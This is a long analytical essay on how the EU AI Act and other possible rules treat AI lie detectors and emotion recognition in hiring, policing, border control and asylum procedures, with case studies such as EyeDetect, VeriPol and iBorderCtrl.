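The vendor has a better argument based on how the software works. EyeDetect measures signs of mental effort, which is not an emotion in the usual sense, and a neural network may produce its result without inferring any emotion. An example in the 2025 guidelines supports this argument. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden material, because the software does not infer emotions. Using the software would break the ban if it also detected anxiety.

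The exam example has limited relevance to lie detection, because an invigilator could see and check whether a student is looking at notes, while a lie detector is supposed to reveal something hidden. An employer could probably rely on the example to justify checking whether a candidate is reading her answers from a second screen, but not to justify judging whether she believes them. The point about mental effort is harder to dismiss, but the Commission treats attention as something that emotion recognition can infer, even though attention is no more an emotion than effort is.

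The vendor's argument would also give a company a defence if it could not explain what its neural network was responding to, even though a company that openly said its product detected fear would be breaking the law. A court is unlikely to favour a rule that rewards companies for not knowing how their products work.

A hiring tool that infers lies from signs of fear or stress is therefore almost certainly illegal, and one that infers them from mental effort or from unexplained patterns in the face probably is too. If a court decided that a product like EyeDetect was not banned, the product would still be high-risk under point 4(a), because employers would use it to select candidates.

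Whether the ban applies depends on who is testing whom. A police force may use a facial lie detector on a suspect, subject to the high-risk rules, but probably not on someone applying to become an officer. The Commission says the ban does not stop a supermarket from using cameras to detect customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it has sufficient safeguards and does not track its employees. Using the same cameras to infer whether cashiers feel guilty would be illegal.

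### Why the ban does not cover words alone

The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, and the Commission reads the same limit into the ban. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include the face, voice, gait, heartbeat, eye movements and brain activity. Under its 2025 guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from the way someone types, but not software that infers them from the content of a written text.

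The AI Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's condition that the data can uniquely identify someone, so an employer can't defend software that reads candidates' expressions on the grounds that it doesn't identify them.

Spoken interviews are less clear-cut. A voice recording is a source of biometric data, but HireVue's model scores only a transcript, which leaves out the candidate's tone and pitch. The legal position would change if the transcript also marked pauses or speaking speed and the model used them to judge the candidate's state of mind. It could also change if a company fed the recording directly into an audio model. Even if the company told the model to consider only the words, it would struggle to prove that the candidate's tone had no effect on the score.

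The Act's wording leaves some room to argue that word choice is behaviour too, since habits such as how often a person says "I" can help to identify an anonymous author. But this argument conflicts with the Commission's example about written text, and accepting it would mean classifying a great deal of ordinary text software as biometric technology.

Text-only lie detectors can still be high-risk. They fall under point 4(a) when used in recruitment. Point 6(c) covers AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and point 7(c) covers AI that helps authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Some text-only detectors might also count as "similar tools" to polygraphs. The European Commission's border examples include systems that analyse a traveller's "verbal and non-verbal responses", but the Commission does not say whether analysing verbal responses alone would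 be enough to qualify.

An employer probably may not use software to infer from a candidate's face that she is lying, but it may use software to infer this from a lack of detail in her answers, if the software meets the high-risk rules. The ban would therefore not protect a candidate who lost the job because she gave short answers in a second language.

### Six invented systems

The table applies these rules to six imaginary products, following the Commission's interpretation where the Act is unclear.

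| System | Illegal under the ban? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial lie detector for travellers at a border | No | Yes, under 7(a), and perhaps 1(c) if it infers fear |
| Facial lie detector for suspects in a police interview | No | Yes, under 6(b), and perhaps 1(c) if it infers fear |
| Facial lie detector for job candidates | Probably | Yes, under 4(a), if a court finds that the ban does not apply |
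| Text classifier that flags false police reports | No | Probably, under 6(c) |
| Voice software that rates job candidates' excitement | Yes | Does not arise |
| Police transcription tool that only marks changes of tone | No | No, unless it infers emotions |

The text classifier resembles VeriPol. It measures nothing about the complainant's body, so it is unlikely to count as a polygraph. Point 6(c) fits better, but it applies only during a criminal investigation or prosecution. The European Commission gives the example of software that helps police assess a witness's credibility by checking whether her statements are consistent, whether they fit verified facts and whether she has been accurate before. A classifier that looks for phrases typical of false reports makes none of those checks, but police would also use it to decide whether to believe someone.

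Its vendor might argue that the software only sorts reports before the evaluation begins. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. That defence would be weak if a high score could lead officers to call a complainant back for questioning, as it could in Spain.

The voice software for candidates is the clearest case, because the Act lists excitement as an emotion. A call centre may use similar software to train its staff, but only if the people who decide on promotions do not see the results and the results cannot affect the employee's position.

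The transcription tool comes almost directly from the Commission's draft. It notes that a suspect began to speak faster or in a higher tone, but does not conclude whether he told the truth. Its classification depends on what the vendor offers it for. If the vendor advertised these changes in speech as signs of nervousness, the tool would be inferring an emotion and so be high-risk under point 1(c). If the vendor advertised them as signs of lying, point 6(b) would apply.

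An officer may still treat every mark as a sign of lying, whatever the vendor intended. The officer would then be using the tool as a lie detector, although nobody had tested it for that purpose. A regulator could act if a police force made this its policy, but would find it much harder to detect if individual officers did it out of habit.

### The wider ban that Parliament wanted

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, did not include this ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. The proposal treated polygraphs and tools for detecting a person's emotional state as high-risk when police or migration authorities used them. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as health care. The member states' governments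 left this out of the negotiating position they agreed in December 2022.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that would have banned AI that infers emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Even this version would not clearly have outlawed police lie detectors, because it kept polygraphs and similar tools on the list of high-risk systems for police and migration authorities. A court would have had to decide whether using a facial lie detector on suspects counts as inferring emotions, as it would now for one used on job candidates.

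Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023 that kept the ban for workplaces and education, added exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and dropped the ban for law enforcement and border management. The negotiators met in private, so outsiders don't know exactly what Parliament got in return. Recital 44 justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. That does not explain why lawmakers left out borders, where an asylum seeker has even less power over the officer than a job candidate has over an employer.

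This history can support either side of the hiring dispute. Lawmakers considered polygraphs specifically and listed them only for police and migration authorities. A vendor could argue that lawmakers therefore never meant to address lie detectors in hiring. But they may equally have left employers off the list because they assumed the ban already covered lie detectors in hiring.

### Are the guidelines final?

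The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026). It invited comments until 23 July and said formal adoption would follow, according to its official summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version as of early December 2026, so the paragraph separating polygraphs from emotion recognition could still change. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence on whether a lie detector infers an intention.

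Even the final guidelines would not bind the courts. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably follow them anyway until a case reaches that court.

The ban already applies to employers, so a company that uses a facial lie detector on job candidates today is probably breaking the law. A border agency using the same software does not have to meet the high-risk rules in Annex III until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them by 16 months (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

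## What must a permitted lie detector prove under the EU AI Act?

From 2 December 2027, a company that sells a lie detector to European border guards will have to test it, document its accuracy and report that accuracy to the guards. The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, but laboratory results alone probably do not satisfy it, because the system must work for its intended purpose. The company usually decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, and the public will see almost none of that evidence.

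Suppose a company has built an airport kiosk that films travellers while asking about their luggage and plans. It gives a border guard a score for how likely each traveller is to be lying. The company tested it on 200 volunteers, half of whom lied about what was in a bag. The kiosk correctly classified 75% of the liars and 75% of the truthful volunteers. Nobody has checked its scores on real travellers.

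### Could the company avoid the duties?

The company's easiest course would be to argue that the kiosk is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does only one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human review;
- prepare for an assessment.

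The provider decides whether its system qualifies, writes down its reasons and registers the system.

In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission rejects an argument the company could make, that its score merely prepares the guard's decision. A preparatory tool may give an official general information, such as the relevant law, but a credibility score evaluates the individual traveller and so influences the decision about her.

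The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their reliability or behaviour. The European Commission gives this as another reason why police lie detectors cannot use the exemption. The company might fairly reply that judging one answer is different from judging a person's reliability, but the kiosk would still influence the decision.

Dividing the software into parts would not avoid the high-risk rules either. A program that only cleans up recordings and marks points on the face could be exempt if caseworkers use it to review interviews. But if a second program turns those points into a credibility score, the European Commission treats the two as one high-risk system.

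A regulator can overrule a company that wrongly claims the exemption, and can fine it if it made the claim to avoid the rules. Such claims became harder to spot in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and removed the summary of the company's reasons from the register entry. Regulators must now ask for the full assessment to see those reasons.

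### Risks, data and documentation

Under Article 9, the company must identify foreseeable risks to people's rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could easily list the main risks, such as a guard treating a high score as proof or an asylum seeker reacting sharply to a question about an assault. But it cannot say how often either would happen, because its volunteers had nothing to fear. It must also test the kiosk against targets set beforehand to suit the intended purpose, so it cannot choose 75% as the target after seeing its results.

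Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will judge. The company must also state what it assumes the data measure. It knows which volunteers lied, so its labels are good, but its sample is a problem because the volunteers lied on instruction and may resemble each other more than travellers do. If only ten volunteers were over 60 and five of them told the truth, wrongly flagging one of those five would change the measured specificity for older people by 20 percentage points.

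The technical documentation must give the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups, and explain why the company's measures of performance are appropriate. The company can report a sensitivity of 75%, but it tested only 100 liars. The true sensitivity for people like the volunteers could therefore be anywhere from about 66% to 82%, and the company has no figure for travellers.

### Does the Act require the inference to be valid?

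Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article doesn't say what level is appropriate, and the AAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

The company could argue that it only has to measure and declare its system's accuracy. The Act doesn't require a scientific theory linking faces to lies. Lawmakers could have included a rule like the one in the EU's law on diagnostic tests, which requires manufacturers to show that what they measure is associated with the relevant medical condition. Recital 44 mentions serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, yet lawmakers left it legal in most settings. Article 8 also requires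 providers to take account of the state of the art, which for lie detection is not much better than 75% accuracy.

Some compliance advice fits this reading. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* has a yes-or-no item on whether the system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits". But if honest documentation were enough, the word "appropriate" would mean nothing, because a company could sell a lie detector that was no better than a coin toss as long as it declared an accuracy of 50%.

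The argument for a stricter reading starts from the Act's definitions, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the context of use and the claims in the provider's sales material. If a provider advertises that its kiosk detects lying travellers, a test on volunteers with a pretend package does not measure the kiosk's performance. The European Commission also says that the high-risk requirements are there to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended". Listing lie detectors as high-risk determines which rules companies must meet, but does not mean that any product can meet them.

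The stricter reading fits the Act's wording better. Under it, the company would have to show that its scores distinguish lying travellers from truthful ones, but not explain why faces reveal lies. The kiosk should therefore fail for lack of field evidence, whether or not 75% accuracy is enough. It is much less clear how accurate the kiosk would have to be in the field. A regulator might accept 75% if flagged travellers are asked one more question, but not if they are detained for hours. No court appears to have settled the point, and the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

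Article 15 also covers robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make the model fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these rules. It is unclear whether a smuggler who rehearses a calm face counts as an attacker. If he does, the company would need to test the kiosk on people trained to beat it, which it has not done.

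### How could the company get field evidence?

The Act does not apply to research and testing before a product goes on the market, so the company's laboratory study needed no approval under it. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. To try the kiosk on travellers before selling it, the company would need a regulator's approval for its test plan and, in most cases, the travellers' consent.

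Guards would then have to search a random sample of travellers, whatever score the kiosk gave them. By searching 1,000 honest travellers, they could estimate the share it wrongly flags to within about three percentage points. Estimating the share of liars it catches would take far more searches. If one traveller in 1,000 lies about her luggage, guards would have to search about 72,000 people to find the 72 liars needed for an estimate within ten points. Smugglers would also be unlikely to volunteer, and a search cannot reveal a lie about someone's plans.

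The company could therefore measure how often the kiosk wrongly flags truthful people at a reasonable cost, even if it could not measure how often the kiosk misses liars. A regulator could fairly require at least this false-positive rate before anyone uses the kiosk.

After selling the kiosk, the company must keep monitoring how it performs. Unless guards also search some travellers with low scores, the company will learn only about those who were flagged. VeriPol's pilot in Spain had the same limitation.

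### Who checks the evidence?

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a lie detector for borders or police work carries out this assessment alone. The company would review its own documentation and quality controls, declare that the system complies and put the CE mark on it.

Providers of emotion recognition systems face a stricter rule and can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, that body is the national regulator, which must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

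Whether lie detection infers emotions therefore affects who checks a system. If the kiosk treats fear as a sign of lying, a regulator would probably have to examine it before use. If the company says that its neural network finds patterns in faces without inferring any emotion, the company may be the only one to check it. This means a company may face less outside scrutiny if it knows less about how its product works.

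The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems without a new law, but must consider whether enough qualified assessors exist. Outside assessment would also need a suitable method. Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether several of the Act's existing procedures suit AI systems.

### What must the border agency do?

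The company must design the kiosk so that a guard can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and reject its score. The agency must assign this oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out. The company could satisfy much of its duty with a clear screen and a training course, but it could not show that guards will correct the kiosk's mistakes. In the experiments on human oversight, people using software did worse than the software alone. With some exceptions, the Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before officials act on it, but it has no such rule for a verdict of lying.

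The agency must assess how the system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. It has to describe who will be affected, what harm they may suffer, how guards will supervise the system and how people can complain. If the system has 75% specificity, the agency should expect it to flag about a quarter of honest travellers. The agency must send the results of the assessment to the regulator, but does not have to wait for approval.

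The Act doesn't say how to weigh one right against another. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method the European Commission published for EU-funded researchers. Users of the method rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, and do not average the ratings across rights. A border agency that followed it could not offset a severe risk to asylum seekers with a low risk to everyone's privacy. The method was not written for border agencies, but the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for them and other deployers.

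The agency must also tell travellers that it is using a high-risk system on them. A traveller who suffers a seriously harmful decision, such as a refusal of entry, can ask what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision. The agency could reply that the kiosk gave her a high score and that the guard also found her account of her hotel booking unconvincing. This would help her challenge the point about the hotel, but it would not tell her what in her face had raised the score, which the company may not know either. An extra ten-minute interview is probably not serious enough to give her the right to an explanation.

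### What stays hidden

Providers must register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but systems for police, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read that section, and it holds less information than the public part.

| Information | Most high-risk systems | Police and border lie detectors |
|---|---|---|
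| Provider, product name and purpose | Public | Registered but secret |
| Data used and how the system works, in brief | Public | Not registered |
| Instructions for use, with the declared accuracy | Public | Not registered |
| Summary of a public agency's rights assessment | Public | Not registered |

The border agency would learn the declared accuracy from the instructions it receives, but travellers and journalists would have to ask for it. When Civio asked about VeriPol, Spain's Interior Ministry sent links to press releases. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, however, can obtain documents through the regulator when their work requires it.

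Secrecy can be justified, because a smuggler who knows which facial movements the kiosk measures may learn to control them. But publishing the share of honest travellers the kiosk flags would help him little.

Some people may not learn that a lie detector was used on them. When officers use one for law enforcement, the notice rules in the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead, and under these, national law can allow authorities to delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. EU or national law can also make exceptions to the right to an explanation.

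The Act does not cover national security, so an intelligence service could use its own copy of the kiosk to question travellers without registering it or assessing its effect on their rights. The Act would still cover border guards who used the same model for ordinary checks.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027. Parliament voted for the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council of member states did so on 29 June. The two signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the official text does not support this.

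A company that lawfully sells its first kiosk before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private users have no such deadline, so an insurer could keep using an old voice stress analyser indefinitely. This gives companies a reason not to change old software, although VeriPol's makers and users found that a detector can go out of date within a few years.

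The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which would raise the cost of compliance. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Parliament's research service reports that they published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and that the rest were still in development.

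Critics disagree about what should happen next. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

A standard on accuracy could help the kiosk's maker if it described how to design and report a field test. It is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for lie detectors, because it would probably also have to cover software that marks exams or sorts job applications. The company does not need to wait for the standard before measuring how many honest travellers its kiosk would flag.

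## How should law regulate machines that infer mental states?

Critics object that lie detectors do not work, and that using them would be wrong even if they did. Rules that require evidence of accuracy address only the first objection. Addressing the second requires limits on who may use a lie detector, whom they may test, and what they may ask. Lawmakers and critics have proposed five main kinds of rule. One is a full ban, which addresses both objections, but vendors could avoid it by relabelling their products, and it would also forbid a detector that could clear innocent people.

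### Two objections

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, distinguishes two routes to harm, the error pathway and the success pathway. Suppose software tells an employer that an applicant is depressed. She may lose the job for no reason if the software is wrong, but even a correct result reveals something she chose to keep to herself. More accurate software makes the first harm rarer and the second more common, so a law that demands only accuracy could leave some people worse off.

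In *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, the legal scholar Greely thinks the question of whether lie detectors work should come before the ethics of using them. He warns that debating the ethics of effective lie detectors may lead readers to think they already exist. That is a fair warning, but if some use would be wrong at any level of accuracy, lawmakers can forbid it without waiting for accuracy tests.

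The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) raised both objections in one sentence of their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*. They called for a ban on AI "whose scientific validity is not proven" or which is "in direct conflict with essential values of the EU", and gave the polygraph as an example without saying which ground applied to it. A successful field trial would remove only the first ground.

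### A perfect lie detector

A lie detector that was always right would show whether a person believes what she is saying, but not whether her belief is true. It would show nothing if she stayed silent.

Many innocent people would gain from reliable lie detection. Michael Crowe, the 14-year-old who falsely confessed to killing his sister, could have used it to clear himself quickly, and the Spanish robbery victims whom experienced officers disbelieved could have shown they were telling the truth. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* asks why courts should exclude lie detector evidence if it becomes reliable, when they accept other imperfect evidence. Canadian courts exclude the polygraph for a reason that does not depend on its reliability. Greely explains that they apply an old ban on "oath helping", or evidence that merely supports a witness's own word. That rule is easier to defend when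 the supporting evidence is weak than when it is conclusive.

One argument against a perfect lie detector is based on freedom of thought. In 1942 the US Supreme Court justice Frank Murphy called this freedom absolute, because even a tyrannical government is "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". The detector would let a government discover people's thoughts, though not control them. The answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million people, so an official could learn a great deal about someone's politics and religion in a few minutes. The law could limit examiners to questions about a known crime, such as "Did you take the money?", which reveal little about a suspect's other thoughts. This limit would work less well in staff screening, which relies on broad questions.

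The device could also weaken the right to silence by making silence incriminating, even though it cannot make anyone speak. Suppose 10 of 100 suspects are guilty. If all 90 innocent suspects take the test and pass, everyone who refuses is guilty. Judges could tell juries to ignore a refusal, but detectives would still notice it.

*The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control* (Fox, 2009) bases that right on a person's control over her own mind. An essay on the website Edge instead calls the ban on compelled testimony "a relic of a more superstitious time", noting that US courts already allow the state to take blood and saliva from suspects. But giving blood does not require a suspect to tell anyone what she knows. The comparison with blood samples better fits a brain scan that shows whether she recognises a picture of the murder weapon, because she does not have to answer any questions.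 The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, considers such a scan much closer to mind reading than a polygraph. An article from UCLA raises the question of whether prosecutors with a search warrant could force an unwilling suspect to undergo one.

Anyone who makes the privacy argument has to explain what is special about a machine, because people read each other's minds all the time. A mother may see at once that her son is lying about his homework, and few people would say she has violated his privacy. Ryberg considers four differences between this and reading minds with neuroscience: more direct access, greater reliability, less control for the person being read, and more information. He concludes that none of them explains why neuroscience would raise a special privacy problem. His challenge is hard to answer if the objection is to someone learning another person's thoughts, but easier if it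 is to giving that knowledge to an official who questions thousands of strangers and can refuse them entry to a country.

The EDPB and EDPS also appeal to dignity, objecting to a computer classifying people's future behaviour "independent of one's own free will". They were writing about software that predicts crime, whereas a lie detector judges what someone has just said. The objection still applies in part to iBorderCtrl, whose designers treated a lie as a sign that the traveller was a risk.

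However, officials already judge people's honesty, often badly. According to Verfassungsblog, several scholars have likened national asylum systems to "refugee roulette" because their decisions seem arbitrary. An applicant might find a perfect machine more respectful than an official who wrongly calls her a liar. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against testing people who have given no cause for suspicion, and weakest when an accused person asks for a test to clear her name.

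Real lie detectors have most of the disadvantages of a perfect one and few of its benefits. A traveller at an inaccurate kiosk must still answer personal questions and may still look suspicious if she refuses, but the machine cannot reliably clear her if she tells the truth.

### Five kinds of rule

The rules differ most in how they would treat a detector that works.

| Rule | Detector no better than guessing | Perfect detector |
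|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Illegal | Illegal |
| Ban by setting | Illegal in some settings, such as hiring | Illegal in the same settings |
| Ban on tools that claim to judge honesty | Illegal for everyone the rule covers | Illegal for the same people |
| Approval after independent field tests | Illegal | Legal |
| Disclosure and a right to contest | Legal if the user tells people | Legal if the user tells people |

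### A full ban

Civil-society groups have called for a ban, as have the EU's data protection authorities. Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights network EDRi says in its article *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* that the AI Act must draw "lines in the sand against undignified and scientifically-questionable practices like iBorderCtrl".

iBorderCtrl's developers described the same project as a move "beyond biometrics and onto biomarkers of deceit". As Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report, they thought the tool might work on many kinds of traveller if they trained it on a large and diverse enough set of people. If they are right, the project needed more data, not a ban. The two positions are partly compatible, because the EDPB and EDPS would have exempted some research from their ban on inferring emotions.

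The EU gave iBorderCtrl €4.5 million, and the project planned pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Under a full ban, the developers could perhaps have continued their laboratory work, but the EU would have had little reason to pay for it because no European border agency could have used the result.

iBorderCtrl also included a tool that rated each traveller's risk, so its developers might have avoided the ban by dropping the deception score and feeding the same facial measurements into the risk rating. To prevent this, a ban would have to cover every score that relies on an inferred mental state, whatever the score is called.

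A full ban would also stop police and courts from using a good detector to help innocent people, and lawmakers might not lift the ban when the evidence improved. If Japan banned the polygraph completely, its police would lose the concealed information test, which has a better scientific basis than most lie detection.

### A ban by setting

EU lawmakers chose this kind of rule for emotion recognition, banning it at work and in education. If the ban had applied in 2019, employers in Europe probably could not have used HireVue's software to infer emotions from candidates' faces. Instead, the company analyzed faces until it decided that they added little to its predictions.

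A vendor can try to avoid the ban by marketing its product for a different use. FPF notes that the AI Act does not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, so a company could sell the same camera as a fatigue monitor. It is also unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool that mainly transcribes meetings. Regulators can respond by reading the ban broadly. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, thinks the ban covers intentions as well as emotions.

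The main disadvantage is to people in other settings, though data protection law may help some of them. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to recognise emotions in customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voices. The AI Act's workplace ban would have protected only the employees.

### A ban on tools that claim to judge honesty

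Massachusetts bans employers from using any test meant to detect lies. Greely reports that some US states also protect people from lie detectors when they claim insurance or apply for welfare. A similar rule for benefits in Britain would have prevented Harrow from using voice analysis on claimants and saved the government the cost of the council pilots.

A vendor might avoid such a rule through the name it gives its technology. The British called theirs "voice risk analysis", so a council could say that it was measuring risk, not honesty. A vendor might also argue that its technology is too different for the law to cover. No Lie MRI, which sold brain scans, said that the 1988 US law on lie detectors at work did not apply to it, an argument that Greely calls frivolous.

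Horiuchi would apply the law to any tool whose design, instructions or actual use treated a score as evidence of what a person thinks, feels or intends, whatever the vendor called the score. The law would cover Harrow's software if staff took a change in someone's voice as a reason to doubt her word. It would not cover software that flagged two claims with the same bank account number, because that software infers nothing about the claimants' minds.

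This makes relabelling harder, but regulators would have to find out how an organisation really uses a score. The Massachusetts cases show how difficult that can be for applicants. A ban only on judging honesty would also let employers judge candidates' moods or fears, and it would stop them using a lie detector even if it worked.

### Approval after independent field tests

Greely wants the US to treat lie detectors like new drugs, which companies can sell only after proving to the Food and Drug Administration that they are safe and effective. A bad lie detector can ruin an innocent person's life or let a dangerous person go free. "Ineffective lie detection has only harms," he writes. By contrast, he says society can tolerate exaggerated claims from companies that name stars after their customers, because these do little harm. He would apply the same rule to the polygraph, but thinks it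 is too well established to remove.

An article in Scientific American called for a ban on using brain scans for lie detection outside research until "rigorous, independent, scientific testing" proved they worked. Some researchers have urged government agencies to sponsor impartial clinical trials.

The use of brain scans to detect lies shows why independent testing matters. By March 2007 researchers had published at least 12 studies linking lying to patterns of brain activity, and companies were already selling scans. But only three of the studies tried to identify individual liars, the largest tested 31 people, and no other laboratory had repeated any of them. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) reports that companies marketed the scans for choosing staff and protecting national security, and that litigants asked at least three US courts to accept the results.

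An approval rule could have changed Michael Crowe's case. Detectives tested him with the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer in 1998, about ten years before the National Institute of Justice described the Oklahoma jail study. In that study, the software flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies. If the manufacturer had needed approval, a study like this would have had to come first, and the software should have failed.

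A vendor could try to avoid approval by selling its product as a stress monitor and letting police decide for themselves who is lying. Regulators would also have to approve particular uses, such as questioning a suspect, and stop agencies from using the product for others, such as screening travellers.

Testing would be expensive, and Greely leaves open who should pay, how many people the trials should include and "How effective is effective enough?" Approval could also make a mediocre detector more influential, because police could cite the approval whenever a suspect challenged a result. Approval would not address the second objection, since even a perfect detector could be used to question people about their politics.

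### Disclosure and a right to contest

Disclosure rules are probably the least expensive kind. Illinois already requires employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews. Disclosure to the public matters too. In 2011 the UK Border Agency tested a system that looked for stress and deception in travellers' faces and skin temperature, but Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found that little was known about the results of this and similar trials.

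Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued the European Commission in 2019 to obtain documents about iBorderCtrl. EDRi reports that the EU's General Court recognised a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology and ordered the Commission to release documents it had withheld. But the court protected some of the project's commercial interests.

A right to contest VeriPol's flags would have helped honest complainants whose reports were short because an officer had summarised what they said. A complainant who learned that the software had flagged their report could have asked to add the missing details. Requiring the police to publish how many reports VeriPol flagged would also have let outsiders question its success rate years earlier.

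An agency could avoid the rule by calling its software an internal aid that makes no decisions, much as Spanish police described VeriPol. The woman could add a missing detail, but she could not prove that she was sincere. Disclosure alone would leave useless detectors on the market.

### Combining the rules

Horiuchi proposes combining several of these rules. A tool that infers something as sensitive as a person's intentions would normally be illegal if it affected a major decision and either worked secretly or left people no real choice. Other tools used in major decisions would need validation for that use, independent review and a way for people to challenge the result.

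Under this scheme, a lie-detecting kiosk would normally be illegal at a border if travellers who refused to use it could not enter the country. To use one legally, the agency would need legal authority and would have to show that the kiosk was necessary and proportionate, and that no less intrusive method would work. Better accuracy alone would not be enough. An accused person who freely asked for a test could take one if the test had passed the required checks.

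This scheme seems to answer the perfect-detector problem better than any single rule, because it distinguishes between helping an innocent suspect and questioning everyone. But it would be harder to apply than a full ban. For instance, officials might disagree about whether a job applicant has a real choice if other employers do not use the test. Horiuchi accepts that the thresholds are provisional and that nobody has tested whether the scheme would work.

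### Language models in asylum cases

Software can influence a judgment about someone's honesty without classifying anyone as a liar. The UK Home Office has developed a tool that uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Johari (2026) points out that such a model writes a new account of what an applicant said, rather than just retrieving it.

Suppose an applicant says soldiers came to her village "after the rains began", and the summary changes this to "in October". If she later says they came in September, an official may think she has contradicted herself. EIN, an immigration law website, reports researchers' warnings that software may lose cultural context or shades of meaning and lead officials to disbelieve honest applicants. EuroMeSCo's *The use of AI tools in asylum procedures. Quo vadis?* (2025) warns that AI tools can also weaken the principle of giving applicants the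 benefit of the doubt.

Disclosure would be particularly useful here, because an applicant can recognise a mistake in her own story. But Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, says the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool or let them see and correct the summaries. The Home Office has also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model. A legal opinion the group published in March 2026 concluded that the Home Office's AI tools are probably unlawful.

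The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but Johari argues that asylum authorities must still follow the fair procedures that refugee law requires. Under that law, states may not return people to places where they would be in danger.

Some uses of language models are easier to check. *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) tests models that label how past decisions dealt with credibility. A lawyer can check each label by reading the decision. Such labels might also help reveal which officials are unusually sceptical.

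It would be much harder to regulate an official who pastes an interview into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether the applicant is lying. No vendor has sold the official a lie detector, so a product-approval rule would be difficult to apply. Horiuchi would place most of the responsibility on the agency that uses the answer. The model's developer would have greater duties if it marketed the model for this purpose or knew about the particular use.

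### Brain data

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology (devices that measure or influence the nervous system). The recommendation is not binding, as UN News notes, but governments can base national laws on it.

The recommendation also covers other data that people use to infer mental states. A brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions gives the examples of eye tracking, which EyeDetect uses, and skin conductance, which the polygraph records. The recommendation asks governments to prevent unlawful surveillance of mental states and to ensure that workers use neurotechnology only if they freely choose to.

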